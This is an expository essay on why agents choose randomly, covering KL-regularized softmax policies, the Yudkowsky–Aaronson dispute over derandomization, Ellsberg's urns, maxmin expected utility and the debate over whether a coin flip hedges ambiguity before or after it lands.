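# Random Choice as a Hedge Against Ambiguity and as a By-product of Costly Attention

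## What is a stochastic policy, and why would an optimizer ever use one?

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given situation. A stochastic policy gives each available action a probability and draws one according to those probabilities. Footballers taking penalties behave roughly this way, and so do language models when they produce the next word.

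Decision theorists have long found random choice odd, since an agent that knows its best action seems to gain nothing by sometimes taking another. Two things could explain it. The agent may not know the probabilities or rewards it faces, and a mixture of actions may protect it against the bad cases. In this case, called hedging randomness, the agent prefers the mixture to any single action in it. Alternatively, choosing precisely may take effort, so the agent stops before its choice is exact. This leaves by-product randomness, which the agent would remove if precision took no effort.

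### The softmax formula

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are, and for a policy p over actions x it equals −Σ p(x) log p(x). It is zero when one action is certain, and its maximum is log N, reached when all N actions are equally likely.

Many models of imprecise choice start from a default distribution over actions, the reference policy p₀. It may stand for an agent's habits, or for the behaviour of an AI model before further training. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a policy departs from the reference. It is the average log-ratio of the two sets of probabilities:

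KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

When the reference policy is uniform over N actions, the KL divergence from it to the policy p equals log N minus the entropy of p, so penalizing the divergence rewards entropy.

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, study an agent that maximizes expected reward minus such a penalty:

F(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − (1/β) KL(p‖p₀)

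Here r(x) is the reward of action x. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly reward outweighs the penalty, and 1/β is the price of one unit of information in units of reward. The policy that maximizes F is the KL-regularized policy:

pᵦ(x) = p₀(x) exp(β r(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) exp(β r(x))

Each action's probability is thus proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of β times its reward. This policy, pᵦ, maximizes the objective, which can be rewritten as F(p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖pᵦ). The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when p equals pᵦ, so every other policy does worse.

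Suppose there are three actions with rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, and a uniform reference policy. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| β | Reward 1 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 45.7% | 37.4% | 16.8% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 0.61 |
| 50 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | almost 0 | under 0.001 |

At β = 0 the agent follows the reference policy. As β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the best action, though at β = 5 it still takes the second-best action about a quarter of the time. The agent never takes an action that has zero probability under the reference policy, whatever the value of β and however high the reward.

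The KL-regularized policy is one kind of soft-optimizing policy, meaning one that favours high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. Another is the quantilizer, which draws at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a reference policy's actions.

### Why a plain maximizer never needs a coin

Without the penalty, the objective is expected utility, Σ p(x) E[U|x], where E[U|x] is the utility the agent expects from action x. This is a weighted average of the actions' expected utilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. In the example above, the policy at β = 5 has an expected utility of about 0.94, while always taking the first action gives 1. If two actions tie for best, any mixture of them gives the same expected utility as either one alone.

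Geometrically, the possible policies over three actions form a triangle whose corners are the deterministic policies. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so it slopes evenly across the triangle, and at least one corner has the highest value. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal, as Ortega and Lee note, even when the outcome of the chosen action is uncertain.

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, generalizes the argument to any convex way of valuing policies, meaning one in which a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of its parts. Randomizing can therefore be strictly better only if the value function is not convex. The argument also applies to games, as long as the player assigns a probability to each of the opponent's moves. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who thinks rock is even slightly more likely than paper or scissors does strictly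 better by always playing paper than by any mixture.

A strict preference for mixing thus must come from a non-linear objective, a constraint or an opponent. The KL penalty is non-linear and moves the optimum away from deterministic policies. Maxmin expected utility is also non-linear. It ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of candidate probability distributions. This rule suits an agent facing ambiguity, who cannot settle on a single probability for each event. An example is a bet on Ellsberg's urn, where nobody knows the mix of colours.

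Icard illustrates the effect of a constraint with a driver who will pass 35 stop signs. At each sign there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20 units. Wear on the car compounds, so K stops cost 1.1 to the power K. A driver who can remember earlier signs has no need to randomize, because the best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3 signs, at an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver who cannot remember them cannot follow this plan. If she always stops, her expected cost is about 28.1, and if she never stops, it is about 71. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 lowers her expected cost to about 27.4.

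An optimizer has reason to randomize against an opponent who can respond to the policy itself. If the opponent learns a rock-paper-scissors player's probabilities before moving, he can exploit any departure from equal odds. People and programs also randomize to explore options they know little about, to stay unpredictable, to make up for limited memory, or because they do not rank the options at all.

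### The dispute over "Worse Than Random"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog essay *Worse Than Random* (2008) uses similar reasoning to argue for a general suspicion of randomized methods. One example is a combination lock with 20 numbers and four positions, which has 160,000 combinations. A program that enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it, while one that enters random combinations will need 160,000 tries on average. The random program is better because a combination that failed once will fail again, and anyone who understands this can write a program that tries the combinations in order. That program needs about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000.

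Yudkowsky's general principle is that anyone who knows enough to show that a deterministic method is worse than a random one also knows enough to build a deterministic method that beats the random one. He allowed exceptions for adversaries who try to predict the program, and for cases where using all the available knowledge would take more computation than it is worth. Randomizing against a predictor is a form of hedging, while in the second case the randomness is a by-product of saving computation.

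The next day Yudkowsky addressed an apparent counterexample in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008). The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts. It gives each expert a weight, halves that weight each time the expert is wrong, and follows the side with more weight. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n). A randomized version picks each side with a probability equal to its share of the weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. For large m, this bound is little more than half the first.

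Yudkowsky traced the gain to the worst case behind the deterministic bound, in which just over half of the weight is on the wrong answer at every mistake. Randomizing replaces each of those certain mistakes with a roughly even chance of error. The better bound fails if an adversary who picks the data can foresee the random bits. Yudkowsky predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary data, and a commenter who simulated experts with independent errors reported that it did.

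Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, conceded part of this in the comments. He wrote that randomness provably never helps on average once someone fixes a probability distribution over the inputs. But it can help in the worst case. For example, suppose a program is given a string of n bits, exactly a quarter of which are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half, and must determine which half contains them. Every deterministic program has some input on which it must read n/4 + 1 bits to be sure. A program that reads bits at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a 1 on each read, so it needs about four reads on average, whatever the string. With a million bits, the deterministic program needs 250,001 reads in the worst case, while the random one still needs only about four on average.

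Another commenter objected that Aaronson was comparing a worst case with an average. He was, but the average is over the program's own coin flips and assumes nothing about the string. A deterministic program has no coin flips, so averaging its performance requires assuming a distribution over strings. If that assumption is wrong, the strings on which the program does badly may be common.

Yudkowsky and Aaronson differed over worst-case analysis. Yudkowsky replied that "worst case" here means an adversarial superintelligence able to read everything except the bits labelled random. Aaronson accepted the description but said computer scientists reason this way because they do not presume to know which inputs a program will receive. Yudkowsky held that once you know the distribution of inputs you should work with it, and Aaronson called that "an enormous 'once'". Bad inputs can also occur without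 an adversary. Other commenters pointed out that simple versions of the sorting method quicksort are slowest on lists that are already in order, and such lists are common.

*The Power of Noise* (2014), a later essay on the exchange, grants that a Bayesian's best strategy is always deterministic but sides with Aaronson. Its most practical argument is about software design. A programmer can check whether a single input meets a component's specification, but can't tell from a single input whether inputs in general follow a promised distribution. A component that depends on such a promise also requires the components that supply its inputs to keep it.

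*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a recent successor on the derandomizing side. ARC conjectures that an estimator with a suitable explanation of a neural network's structure can estimate the network's average output as accurately as random sampling in the same running time. Suppose a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about 3 million samples, whereas direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸. ARC reports estimators that match sampling on a few mathematical problems, but the general claim remains a conjecture. It also assumes access to the network's structure, whereas the string in Aaronson's example is a black box.

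So the linearity argument holds whenever the agent has a probability distribution it can trust. Without one, unpredictable random bits can give the agent a guarantee that no deterministic program matches.

### The reason for randomness and its effect

An agent's reason for randomizing is separate from the effect the randomness has. The agent randomizes either as a hedge against ambiguity or as a by-product of limiting the effort it spends on precision, depending on what it values and how much effort precision takes. In either case, the effect depends only on the policy's probabilities and the errors that might occur.

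To state the effect exactly, take a set of possible errors and write r_e(x) for the true reward of action x under error e. A policy's worst case is its lowest expected reward over the set, with the error already in place before the draw. Randomness is protective when this worst case is better than that of the best deterministic policy:

minₑ Σ p(x) r_e(x) > maxₓ minₑ r_e(x)

Two agents who choose each action with the same probabilities get the same protection against the same errors, whatever their reasons for randomizing. In ordinary life, people randomize both for protection and for other reasons, and in either case they sometimes get protection and sometimes don't.

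Randomizing can be a protective hedge, as in a penalty kick. In a simple model, the kicker scores exactly when the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. A kicker who always shoots left never scores against a keeper who always dives left, while one who shoots left or right with equal probability scores half the time whichever way the keeper dives. Icard observes that a kicker has no time to work out a strategy that would reliably score more than half the time.

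A hedge can also fail. Suppose two roads lead to the airport, each taking 40 minutes, and a closure adds an hour. A traveller who fears that one of them is closed, but doesn't know which, flips a coin. This cuts her worst-case expected time from 100 minutes to 70. But if both roads cross the same bridge and the bridge is closed, the trip takes 100 minutes however the coin lands, even though she flipped it for the same reason.

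Randomness can protect against an adversary even when it is only a by-product of limited effort. Suppose a warehouse guard makes one round a night, at whatever hour he finishes his paperwork. He would keep a fixed hour if that took no effort, but a burglar could easily avoid a fixed hour. If his rounds scatter evenly over four hours, a burglar who knows his habits still has a one-in-four chance of meeting him. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar effect in search. An agent that can inspect only a few of a very large number of options draws candidates at random and accepts one that is good enough, whereas an agent with unlimited capacity would inspect them all and take the best. For the limited agent, the random order also guards against an adversary who has arranged the options to exploit a fixed order of inspection.

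A tired shopper who grabs a carton of milk without reading the dates gets no such benefit. Suppose one carton is dated four days later than the rest, and the printed dates are wrong by at most a day. That carton is the best choice under every error in the set, so always taking it has the best worst case. Choosing at random saves her a few seconds of reading but sometimes gets her older milk.

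## Why would an ambiguity-averse agent prefer a coin flip to either bet?

The standard example of randomizing as a hedge starts with two urns that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Each urn holds 100 balls, each red or black. One has exactly 50 of each colour. The other could have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A player bets on a colour, draws one ball and wins $100 if the colour matches.

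Ellsberg reported that most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer the known urn to the unknown one. No assignment of probabilities fits these preferences. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black. The two probabilities would then sum to less than one, even though one of the colours must come up.

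Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, but the pattern has since proved robust in the laboratory, as Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang note in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023). Ellsberg also found that some thoughtful people kept to their choices after seeing the conflict, including L. J. Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice the pattern violates.

Ellsberg's explanation was ambiguity. People judge both how likely an event is and how much they can rely on the information behind that estimate. Someone facing the unknown urn may be able to rule out some mixes of colours, but many reasonable ones remain.

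### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, set out maxmin expected utility formally. The agent has a utility function u and a set C of candidate probability distributions over the states of the world, such as the colour of the ball. An act f gives an outcome in each state. The value of the act is then:

V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) u(f(s))

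Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and the agent thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn lies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected utilities are then:

| Option | Chance of red 0.3 | Chance of red 0.5 | Chance of red 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Bet on black | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Let a fair coin pick the colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
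| Bet on the known urn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent avoids the unknown urn if it has to name a colour, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did. But if it can choose the colour by flipping a fair coin, the two urns are equally good. If the chance of red is p, the agent wins with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is. The hedge is perfect only if the coin is fair. A coin that picks red 60% of the time guarantees only a 0.46 chance of winning, because the agent is again exposed to an urn with few red balls.

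Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences. The important one here is uncertainty aversion, which Schmeidler had introduced in earlier work. If an agent is indifferent between two acts, it must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one:

f ∼ g implies αf + (1 − α)g ≿ f, for every α between 0 and 1

The symbol ∼ means "is as good as" and ≿ means "is at least as good as". Whichever ball comes out, the mixture gives the agent the outcome of f with probability α and the outcome of g otherwise. An agent that strictly prefers the mixture is hedging, whereas an expected-utility maximizer also satisfies the axiom but is always indifferent between the mixture and either act.

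To allow hedging, Gilboa and Schmeidler had to weaken another axiom of expected utility, independence, which says that mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking. In the urn example, the agent is indifferent between red and black. Mixing each of them half and half with a bet on black turns red into the fair coin, worth 0.5, and leaves black as it was, worth 0.3. The agent now prefers the first mixture to the second, which violates independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third act is equally good in every state and so cannot hedge anything. They prove that preferences satisfy these two axioms, along with standard ones on ordering, continuity and monotonicity, exactly when the maxmin formula represents them for some u and some closed, convex set C.

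The formula favours mixtures because a mixture has a single worst-case distribution, whereas f and g on their own can each have a different one. So V(αf + (1 − α)g) is at least αV(f) + (1 − α)V(g), which means the value function is concave. Icard's argument that randomizing never strictly helps holds for convex value functions, so it does not apply here.

The formula also assumes that the agent does not distort known odds. *Allais, Ellsberg, and preferences for hedging* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2017) drops this assumption and shows that a preference for hedging then need not produce Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose an agent treats a known even chance of winning as worth only 0.25, while its worst case for a bet on the unknown urn is still 0.3. This agent prefers the unknown urn. It also prefers naming a colour to flipping the coin, since the coin offers only a known even chance. Dean and Ortoleva define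 hedging as mixing payoffs rather than probabilities, so their agent can prefer to hedge without preferring the coin flip.

### Raiffa's coin

In 1961, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used the coin flip to argue against ambiguity aversion. As Saito (2011) explains in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Raiffa's point was that anyone can flip a fair coin to choose the colour and so have an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn. Avoiding the unknown urn then looks like an oversight. Ellsberg noted in a footnote that his questions never let people choose both the urn and the colour, and that people who could, as in some of Raiffa's experiments with students, might flip a coin.

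Kuzmics and colleagues use a version in which avoiding the unknown urn means accepting a lower chance of winning than a coin flip would give. The known urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and white is the only bet allowed on it. The unknown urn holds 100 green and yellow balls. Betting on white wins 49% of the time, while flipping a coin between green and yellow wins 50% of the time whatever the urn contains, so the coin flip is strictly better than white.

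Raiffa's argument counts against a habit of avoiding unknown odds, but it does not refute the maxmin rule. A maxmin agent who can use the coin values it at 0.5 and white at 0.49, so it chooses the coin, as Raiffa recommends. It will still give something up to avoid the unknown urn if it has no coin or would not follow the coin after it lands.

Randomizing also makes it harder to infer an agent's reasons from its choices. Kuzmics and colleagues cite an earlier result by Kuzmics that if an ambiguity-averse agent can randomize and commit to the outcome, its choices never conflict with expected utility. A maxmin agent who flips the coin behaves like someone who thinks green and yellow are equally likely and breaks the tie at random. That person would be just as happy to name a colour, but the maxmin agent prefers the coin flip.

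To see whether people accept Raiffa's argument, Kuzmics and colleagues gave each participant one choice among the bets. Some could also choose a coin bet, which the experimenters would carry out. With only the standard instructions, 26% of the people offered the coin bet took it and 37% bet on white. Among those who first watched a short video explaining Raiffa's argument, 67% took the coin bet and 29% bet on white. Another group watched both this video and one that considered the bet after the coin had landed, and 55% of them took the coin bet and 23% bet on white.

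For participants without a coin option, the videos described a coin toss they could do in their heads. After both videos, 58% of them bet on white, compared with 45% with the standard instructions, though this difference could be due to chance. The gap between 58% without the coin option and 23% with it is much clearer, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. It seems that many people avoid the unknown urn because they have not thought of the coin or cannot rely on themselves to use one. The 23% who had the coin option and still bet on white after both videos fit neither expected utility nor the standard models of ambiguity aversion.

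### When does mixing strictly help?

Mixing only sometimes improves the worst case. Let U(x, P) be the expected utility of action x if the distribution P is correct. The worst case of x is the distribution in C that makes U(x, P) lowest. With a finite number of actions, some mixture has a better worst case than every single action exactly when no single action is the best reply to its own worst case. This condition means that, whichever action the agent picked, it would want to switch if it learned that that action's worst case was true.

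One half of the proof is short. Suppose some action x* is the best reply to its own worst case P*. No action does better than x* under P*, so no mixture p does either:

min over P of U(p, P) ≤ U(p, P*) ≤ U(x*, P*) = min over P of U(x*, P)

No mixture can then improve on x*. The other half uses the minimax theorem of game theory. When C is closed and convex, the best guarantee that mixing can achieve equals the lowest value, over all P in C, of what the best action earns under P. Let P* be a distribution at which that lowest value occurs. If some single action x* already achieves the guarantee, it earns at least that much under P*, and no action earns more. So x* is a best reply to P*, and P* is a worst case for x*. (An action may have several worst cases, and it is enough for it to be the best reply to one of them.)

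In the urn example, a bet on red does worst when the chance of red is 0.3, but black would be the better bet in that case. A bet on black does worst when the chance of red is 0.7, where red would be better. Because the other bet is better in each bet's worst case, flipping a coin to choose between them raises the agent's worst-case chance of winning.

If all the actions share a worst case, mixing cannot help, because no mixture does better in that case than the best single action. This is why flipping a coin did not help the traveller when both roads crossed the same closed bridge. Mixing can also fail to help when the worst cases differ. Suppose the agent learns that the chance of red is between 0.55 and 0.7. A bet on red does worst when the chance is 0.55 and a bet on black does worst when it is 0.7, but red is the better bet in both cases. The agent therefore bets on red, which guarantees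 at least a 0.55 chance of winning, compared with 0.5 from the coin flip.

The same condition determines whether any policy can be protective against a given set of reward errors. The errors replace the probability distributions, and the set must include every weighted average of them. Adding these averages doesn't change any policy's worst case, because expected reward is linear in the errors.

### More ambiguity, less randomness

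If the chance of red is again between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent is also offered a sure payoff of 0.55, it takes the sure payoff with certainty. Giving the coin flip any positive probability w would lower its guarantee to 0.55 − 0.05w. The sure payoff is worth the same under every distribution, so every distribution is a worst case for it, including the one that makes red and black equally likely. Under that distribution, the sure payoff beats both bets. Widening the range to include every possible mix of colours makes the agent more cautious about the urn, but it still doesn't randomize.

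More ambiguity can also make an agent stop randomizing. Suppose the unknown urn may contain some green balls, on which both bets lose, and red makes up between 30% and 70% of the rest. The sure payoff is now only 0.4. If the agent thinks at most 10% of the balls are green, the coin guarantees 0.45 and the agent flips it. If it thinks up to 30% may be green, the coin guarantees only 0.35 and the agent takes the sure payoff. The entropy of its policy drops from log 2, about 0.69, to zero. An agent that faces no ambiguity doesn't need the coin either. An observer therefore cannot tell how ambiguity-averse an agent is from how random its choices are.

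### Choices that cannot be split

An agent who can divide her stake can also hedge without randomizing. If she puts $50 on red and $50 on black at even odds, she ends up with $100 whichever ball comes out. Flipping a coin to decide which color gets the whole $100 also gives her $100 on average, but she ends up with either $200 or nothing. If each extra dollar is worth less to her, she is better off splitting the stake.

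Suppose the agent can always choose the average of any set of actions, and in every state this average does at least as well as a random draw from them does in expectation. Then for any random policy, there is a deterministic one that does at least as well in every state, and therefore in the worst case. The agent can strictly benefit from a coin only when it cannot choose the average or the average does badly. For example, if a town can afford one clinic and is choosing between the north and south banks of a river, the average location is in the river, where a clinic would be of no use.

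In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) asked students in a laboratory and members of a large American survey panel to split 100 tokens between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, depending on an event whose probability they were not told. The great majority made choices that no expected-utility maximizer would make, assuming they did not enjoy risk. Maxmin expected utility accounted for only one person in the whole sample whom expected utility did not. The maxmin rule may be a poor description of how people invest, whatever its merits as advice or as a design for an artificial agent.

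### Why experimenters randomize

In a medical trial, the experimenter must either give each patient the drug or not. If she trusted her beliefs about the patients completely, she could choose the most informative way to assign them and would have no reason to randomize. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, study an experimenter who trusts her beliefs only in part. She weighs how well a design performs under those beliefs against how well it is guaranteed to perform if they are wrong. They find that randomizing is optimal when the sample is large and she cares enough about the guarantee.

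Random assignment gives more protection as the sample grows. Suppose a trial tests a useless drug on 20 patients, 10 of whom will recover in any case, and the experimenter gives the drug to 10 patients. If she uses a fixed assignment, a sceptic can imagine that the 10 treated patients are exactly the 10 who were going to recover, so the drug appears to cure everyone who takes it. If she draws the 10 at random, the chance of this is 1 in 184,756, whichever patients were going to recover. With 4 patients, 2 of whom will recover and 2 of whom get the drug, the chance is 1 in 6, so the sceptic's objection is still reasonable.

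Random assignment can produce lopsided groups, for instance with most of the older patients on the drug. Many experimenters therefore rerandomize, drawing several assignments and keeping one in which the groups look similar. Banerjee and colleagues show that this improves the design, as judged by the experimenter's own beliefs, but weakens its guarantee, though very slowly as the number of draws grows. In the trial with 20 patients, an experimenter who draws 100 assignments and keeps the best-balanced one can end up with the disastrous assignment only if it was among the 100, which still has a chance below 1 in 1,800.

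They also advise experimenters to aim for a fixed quantile of balance, such as the best 1% of assignments, rather than a fixed level. In this trial, the best 1% always leaves about 1,800 assignments to draw from. A strict enough level might leave only two or three, which would be close to using a fixed assignment.

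## Does the coin flip still help after it has landed?

An agent who puts the chance of red in the unknown urn between 0.3 and 0.7 values the coin flip at 0.5. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds a bet on either red or black, and each is worth only 0.3 in the worst case. It therefore ends up with one of the bets it wanted to avoid. Saito raises this objection to Raiffa's argument for the coin.

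The objection applies when the coin lands before the agent learns the colour of the ball, which economists call ex-ante randomization. In ex-post randomization, everyone sees the ball's colour before the coin flip determines which colour the agent has bet on. The agent never holds an ambiguous bet, because it has an even chance of winning whether the ball is red or black. Someone else has to flip the coin, or the agent would simply bet on the colour it can see.

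Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty-aversion axiom concerns ex-post mixtures. To value an ordinary coin flip at 0.5, an agent must also accept the reversal-of-order axiom, which Saito traces to work by Anscombe and Aumann in 1963. If ⊕ stands for mixing two acts before the state is known and + for mixing them afterwards, the axiom is:

αf ⊕ (1 − α)g ∼ αf + (1 − α)g

An expected-utility maximizer always satisfies this, since averaging over the coin and then the ball gives the same number as the opposite order. A maxmin agent also takes a minimum over probability distributions, and the result can depend on whether it takes that minimum before or after averaging over the coin.

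Saito compares two coin flips to show what the axiom leaves out. In the first, the coin picks between a bet on red and a bet on black. In the second, the agent wins on heads and loses on tails, whatever the ball's colour. For each colour, both flips give an even chance of winning, so the axiom treats them as equally good. But once the coin lands, the first flip leaves the agent with an ambiguous bet, and the second with a certain win or loss. Saito's weaker axiom requires indifference between two randomizations only if they match both state by state and in the value of the acts they may yield.

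### A weight on the whole mixture

From this axiom and versions of Gilboa and Schmeidler's, Saito derives a formula with one extra parameter, δ. Let p(f) be the probability that the coin selects act f. The value of the randomization is:

V(p) = δ · min over P in C of Σ p(f) Σ P(s) u(f(s)) + (1 − δ) · Σ p(f) [min over P in C of Σ P(s) u(f(s))]

The first term is the value of the whole mixture under a single worst-case distribution. The second is the average of the acts' values, each under its own worst-case distribution. In the urn example, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.3, so the coin flip is worth 0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ), or 0.3 + 0.2δ.

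| δ | Value of the coin flip | Better than naming a colour (0.3)? | Better than a known 49% chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.20 | No | No |
| 0 | 0.30 | Equally good | No |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | Yes | Equally good |
| 1 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |

An agent with δ = 1 satisfies the reversal-of-order axiom and accepts Raiffa's argument in full. An agent with δ = 0 gains nothing from flipping, and one with a negative δ would rather name a colour than let the coin decide.

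The coin is better than naming a colour for any positive δ, but it beats a known 49% chance only if δ exceeds 0.95. This threshold rises with the ambiguity. If the chance of red lies between 0.48 and 0.52, δ must exceed 0.5, whereas if it could be anything from 0 to 1, δ must exceed 0.98. An agent can therefore value the coin highly and still prefer a slightly lower known chance to betting on the unknown urn.

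Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, defend an agent who always treats the coin as landing first. In the urn example, this agent behaves as if δ were 0. They point out that the coin-chosen bet, which wins on heads with a red ball or tails with a black one, can be described in two ways. One can say that a fair coin determines which of two ambiguous bets the agent holds, which sounds like a hedge, or that a draw from an ambiguous urn determines whether the agent holds a bet on heads or a bet on tails. In the second description, the agent starts with two bets at known odds and makes the choice between them depend on an unknown urn, which an ambiguity-averse agent might well dislike.

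Either way, the payoffs are the same and the overall chance of winning is ½ for any mix of balls. The second description therefore matters only to an agent who cares about its position after the coin has landed. Monet and Vergopoulos hold that neither order is more plausible in general, and that many decision problems do not specify an order.

### What is already settled when the coin lands

Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, trace the value of the flip to the agent's beliefs about how the unknown odds come about. Economists use the word "nature" for whatever process settles the uncertain facts. In Ke and Zhang's model, the agent believes that nature has picked a scenario before the agent moves, and will pick a probability distribution from within that scenario afterwards. A scenario is a set of distributions. The agent doesn't know which scenario holds, so it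 assumes the worst one for its whole randomization. Within the scenario, it assumes the worst distribution for whichever act the coin selects:

V(p) = min over scenarios M of Σ p(f) [min over P in M of Σ P(s) u(f(s))]

Suppose the chance of red is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the exact number is already fixed. Each scenario then contains a single distribution, and the coin flip is worth 0.5. If the number isn't fixed, the only scenario is the whole range, and the coin flip is worth 0.3.

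An intermediate case has two scenarios, one with a chance of red between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other with a chance between 0.5 and 0.7. In the second, a bet on red is worth 0.5 and a bet on black 0.3, so choosing by coin flip is worth 0.4. The same holds in the first with the colours swapped. Betting on red without the flip is worth only 0.3, because the first scenario might hold. The flip thus protects the agent against not knowing which scenario holds, but not against the uncertainty about the chance of red within each scenario.

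In this case the coin has the same value as in Saito's formula with δ = 0.5, but for a different reason. Saito's δ describes the agent's attitude and could take any value for the same urn. Ke and Zhang's scenarios describe what the agent believes about the order of events, so the value of the flip should change if the urn is filled earlier or later.

For the traveller with two roads to the airport, it matters whether a road is closed before or after she flips the coin. Flipping helps her if a flood closed one of the roads overnight, but not if someone might wait until she sets off and then close the road she has taken.

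### An agent that would rather not flip

*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) models an agent who dislikes ex-ante randomization because it makes more unknown events relevant. The paper's example is a $100 bet that the temperature in Athens will be at least 20°C, and the same bet on Beijing. An agent who knows little about either city has to think about only one of them to evaluate each bet. If a coin picks the bet, the agent has to think about both cities and still ends up with an ambiguous bet.

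The model gives the agent several possible sets of distributions, with a cost c(M) for adopting each set M. A smaller set, which leaves less ambiguity, costs at least as much as a larger one that contains it. The agent picks one set for the whole randomization:

V(p) = max over M of { Σ p(f) [min over P in M of Σ P(s) u(f(s))] − c(M) }

One interpretation is that the agent can rule out distributions by thinking, which takes effort. Suppose the chance of a warm day in each city lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent can settle on exactly 0.5 for one city through effort that lowers its payoff by 0.15. A bet on Athens is then worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, compared with 0.3 without thinking. With the coin, thinking about one city gives an average of 0.4, or 0.25 after subtracting the effort, and thinking about both gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The agent does best by not thinking, so the coin is worth 0.3,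 which is less than either bet.

This result holds only if the agent does its thinking before the coin lands. If it could wait and think only about the city the coin picked, the randomization would be worth 0.35, the same as each bet.

Akita and Nakamura also give an example in which the agent's ambiguity aversion shows only when a coin is used. In the urn version, the agent can adopt any range of width one half for the chance of red, at no cost. It adopts 0.5 to 1 to evaluate a bet on red and 0 to 0.5 to evaluate a bet on black, so each bet is worth 0.5. Akita and Nakamura interpret this choice of ranges as a form of optimism. When choosing between single bets, the agent therefore makes the same choices as someone who thinks the two colours are equally likely. But when a coin picks the colour, the agent must use a single range for both bets, and every range of that width gives the coin a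 value of 0.25.

### The wish to flip again

An agent that values the flip may be unable to stop flipping. Suppose δ = 1 and the agent can also bet on white, which has a known 49% chance of winning, as in the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues. The agent flips, because 0.5 is better than 0.49, and the coin picks a colour. A bet on that colour is worth 0.3, but another flip is worth 0.5, so the agent flips again, and the same reasoning applies after every flip. Kuzmics and colleagues note that this could go on forever, or that the agent might give up and bet on white.

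Any agent with a positive δ that can reconsider would pay up to 0.2δ to flip again, since the bet it holds is worth 0.3 and a new flip is worth 0.3 + 0.2δ. If each flip cost less than 0.2δ, the agent would keep paying, even though a new flip can only give it one of the same two bets.

Foreseeing the problem does not restore the value of the flip. An agent that knows it will switch to white once the coin has landed expects 0.49 from flipping, the same as from betting on white without a flip.

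One solution is for the agent to commit to the coin's result in advance. If the agent can hand the coin to someone else, or to a machine that will place the bet, the agent chooses only once, between the coin bet and white, and can't reconsider later. Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that some people would want such a device because they cannot commit to a random choice on their own.

Another solution is to judge policies rather than actions. The agent compares policies once, before the flip, and then follows the one with the best guarantee, which is to bet on whichever color the coin picks. If the coin picks red, the agent bets on red without evaluating that bet by itself. This keeps the agent consistent, but the agent must give weight to the bet on black it would have held if the coin had landed the other way, although that can no longer happen. Someone who thinks only the remaining possibilities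 should count will find this hard to justify.

An agent that can't do either might choose not to look. Suppose the result of the flip is in a sealed envelope. The agent keeps its 0.5 if it leaves the envelope shut until after the draw, when it is too late to switch, but if it opens the envelope earlier, it will switch to white and get 0.49. It therefore turns down free information, which an expected-utility maximizer never has reason to do in a problem like this.

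In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein treated behaviour of this kind as evidence that ambiguity aversion is irrational. They argued that ambiguity-averse agents break their own plans, refuse useful information or let options they no longer have influence their choices. They thought Ellsberg's respondents were more likely misapplying a rule of thumb that works well elsewhere, such as being wary of a bet when the other side may know more.

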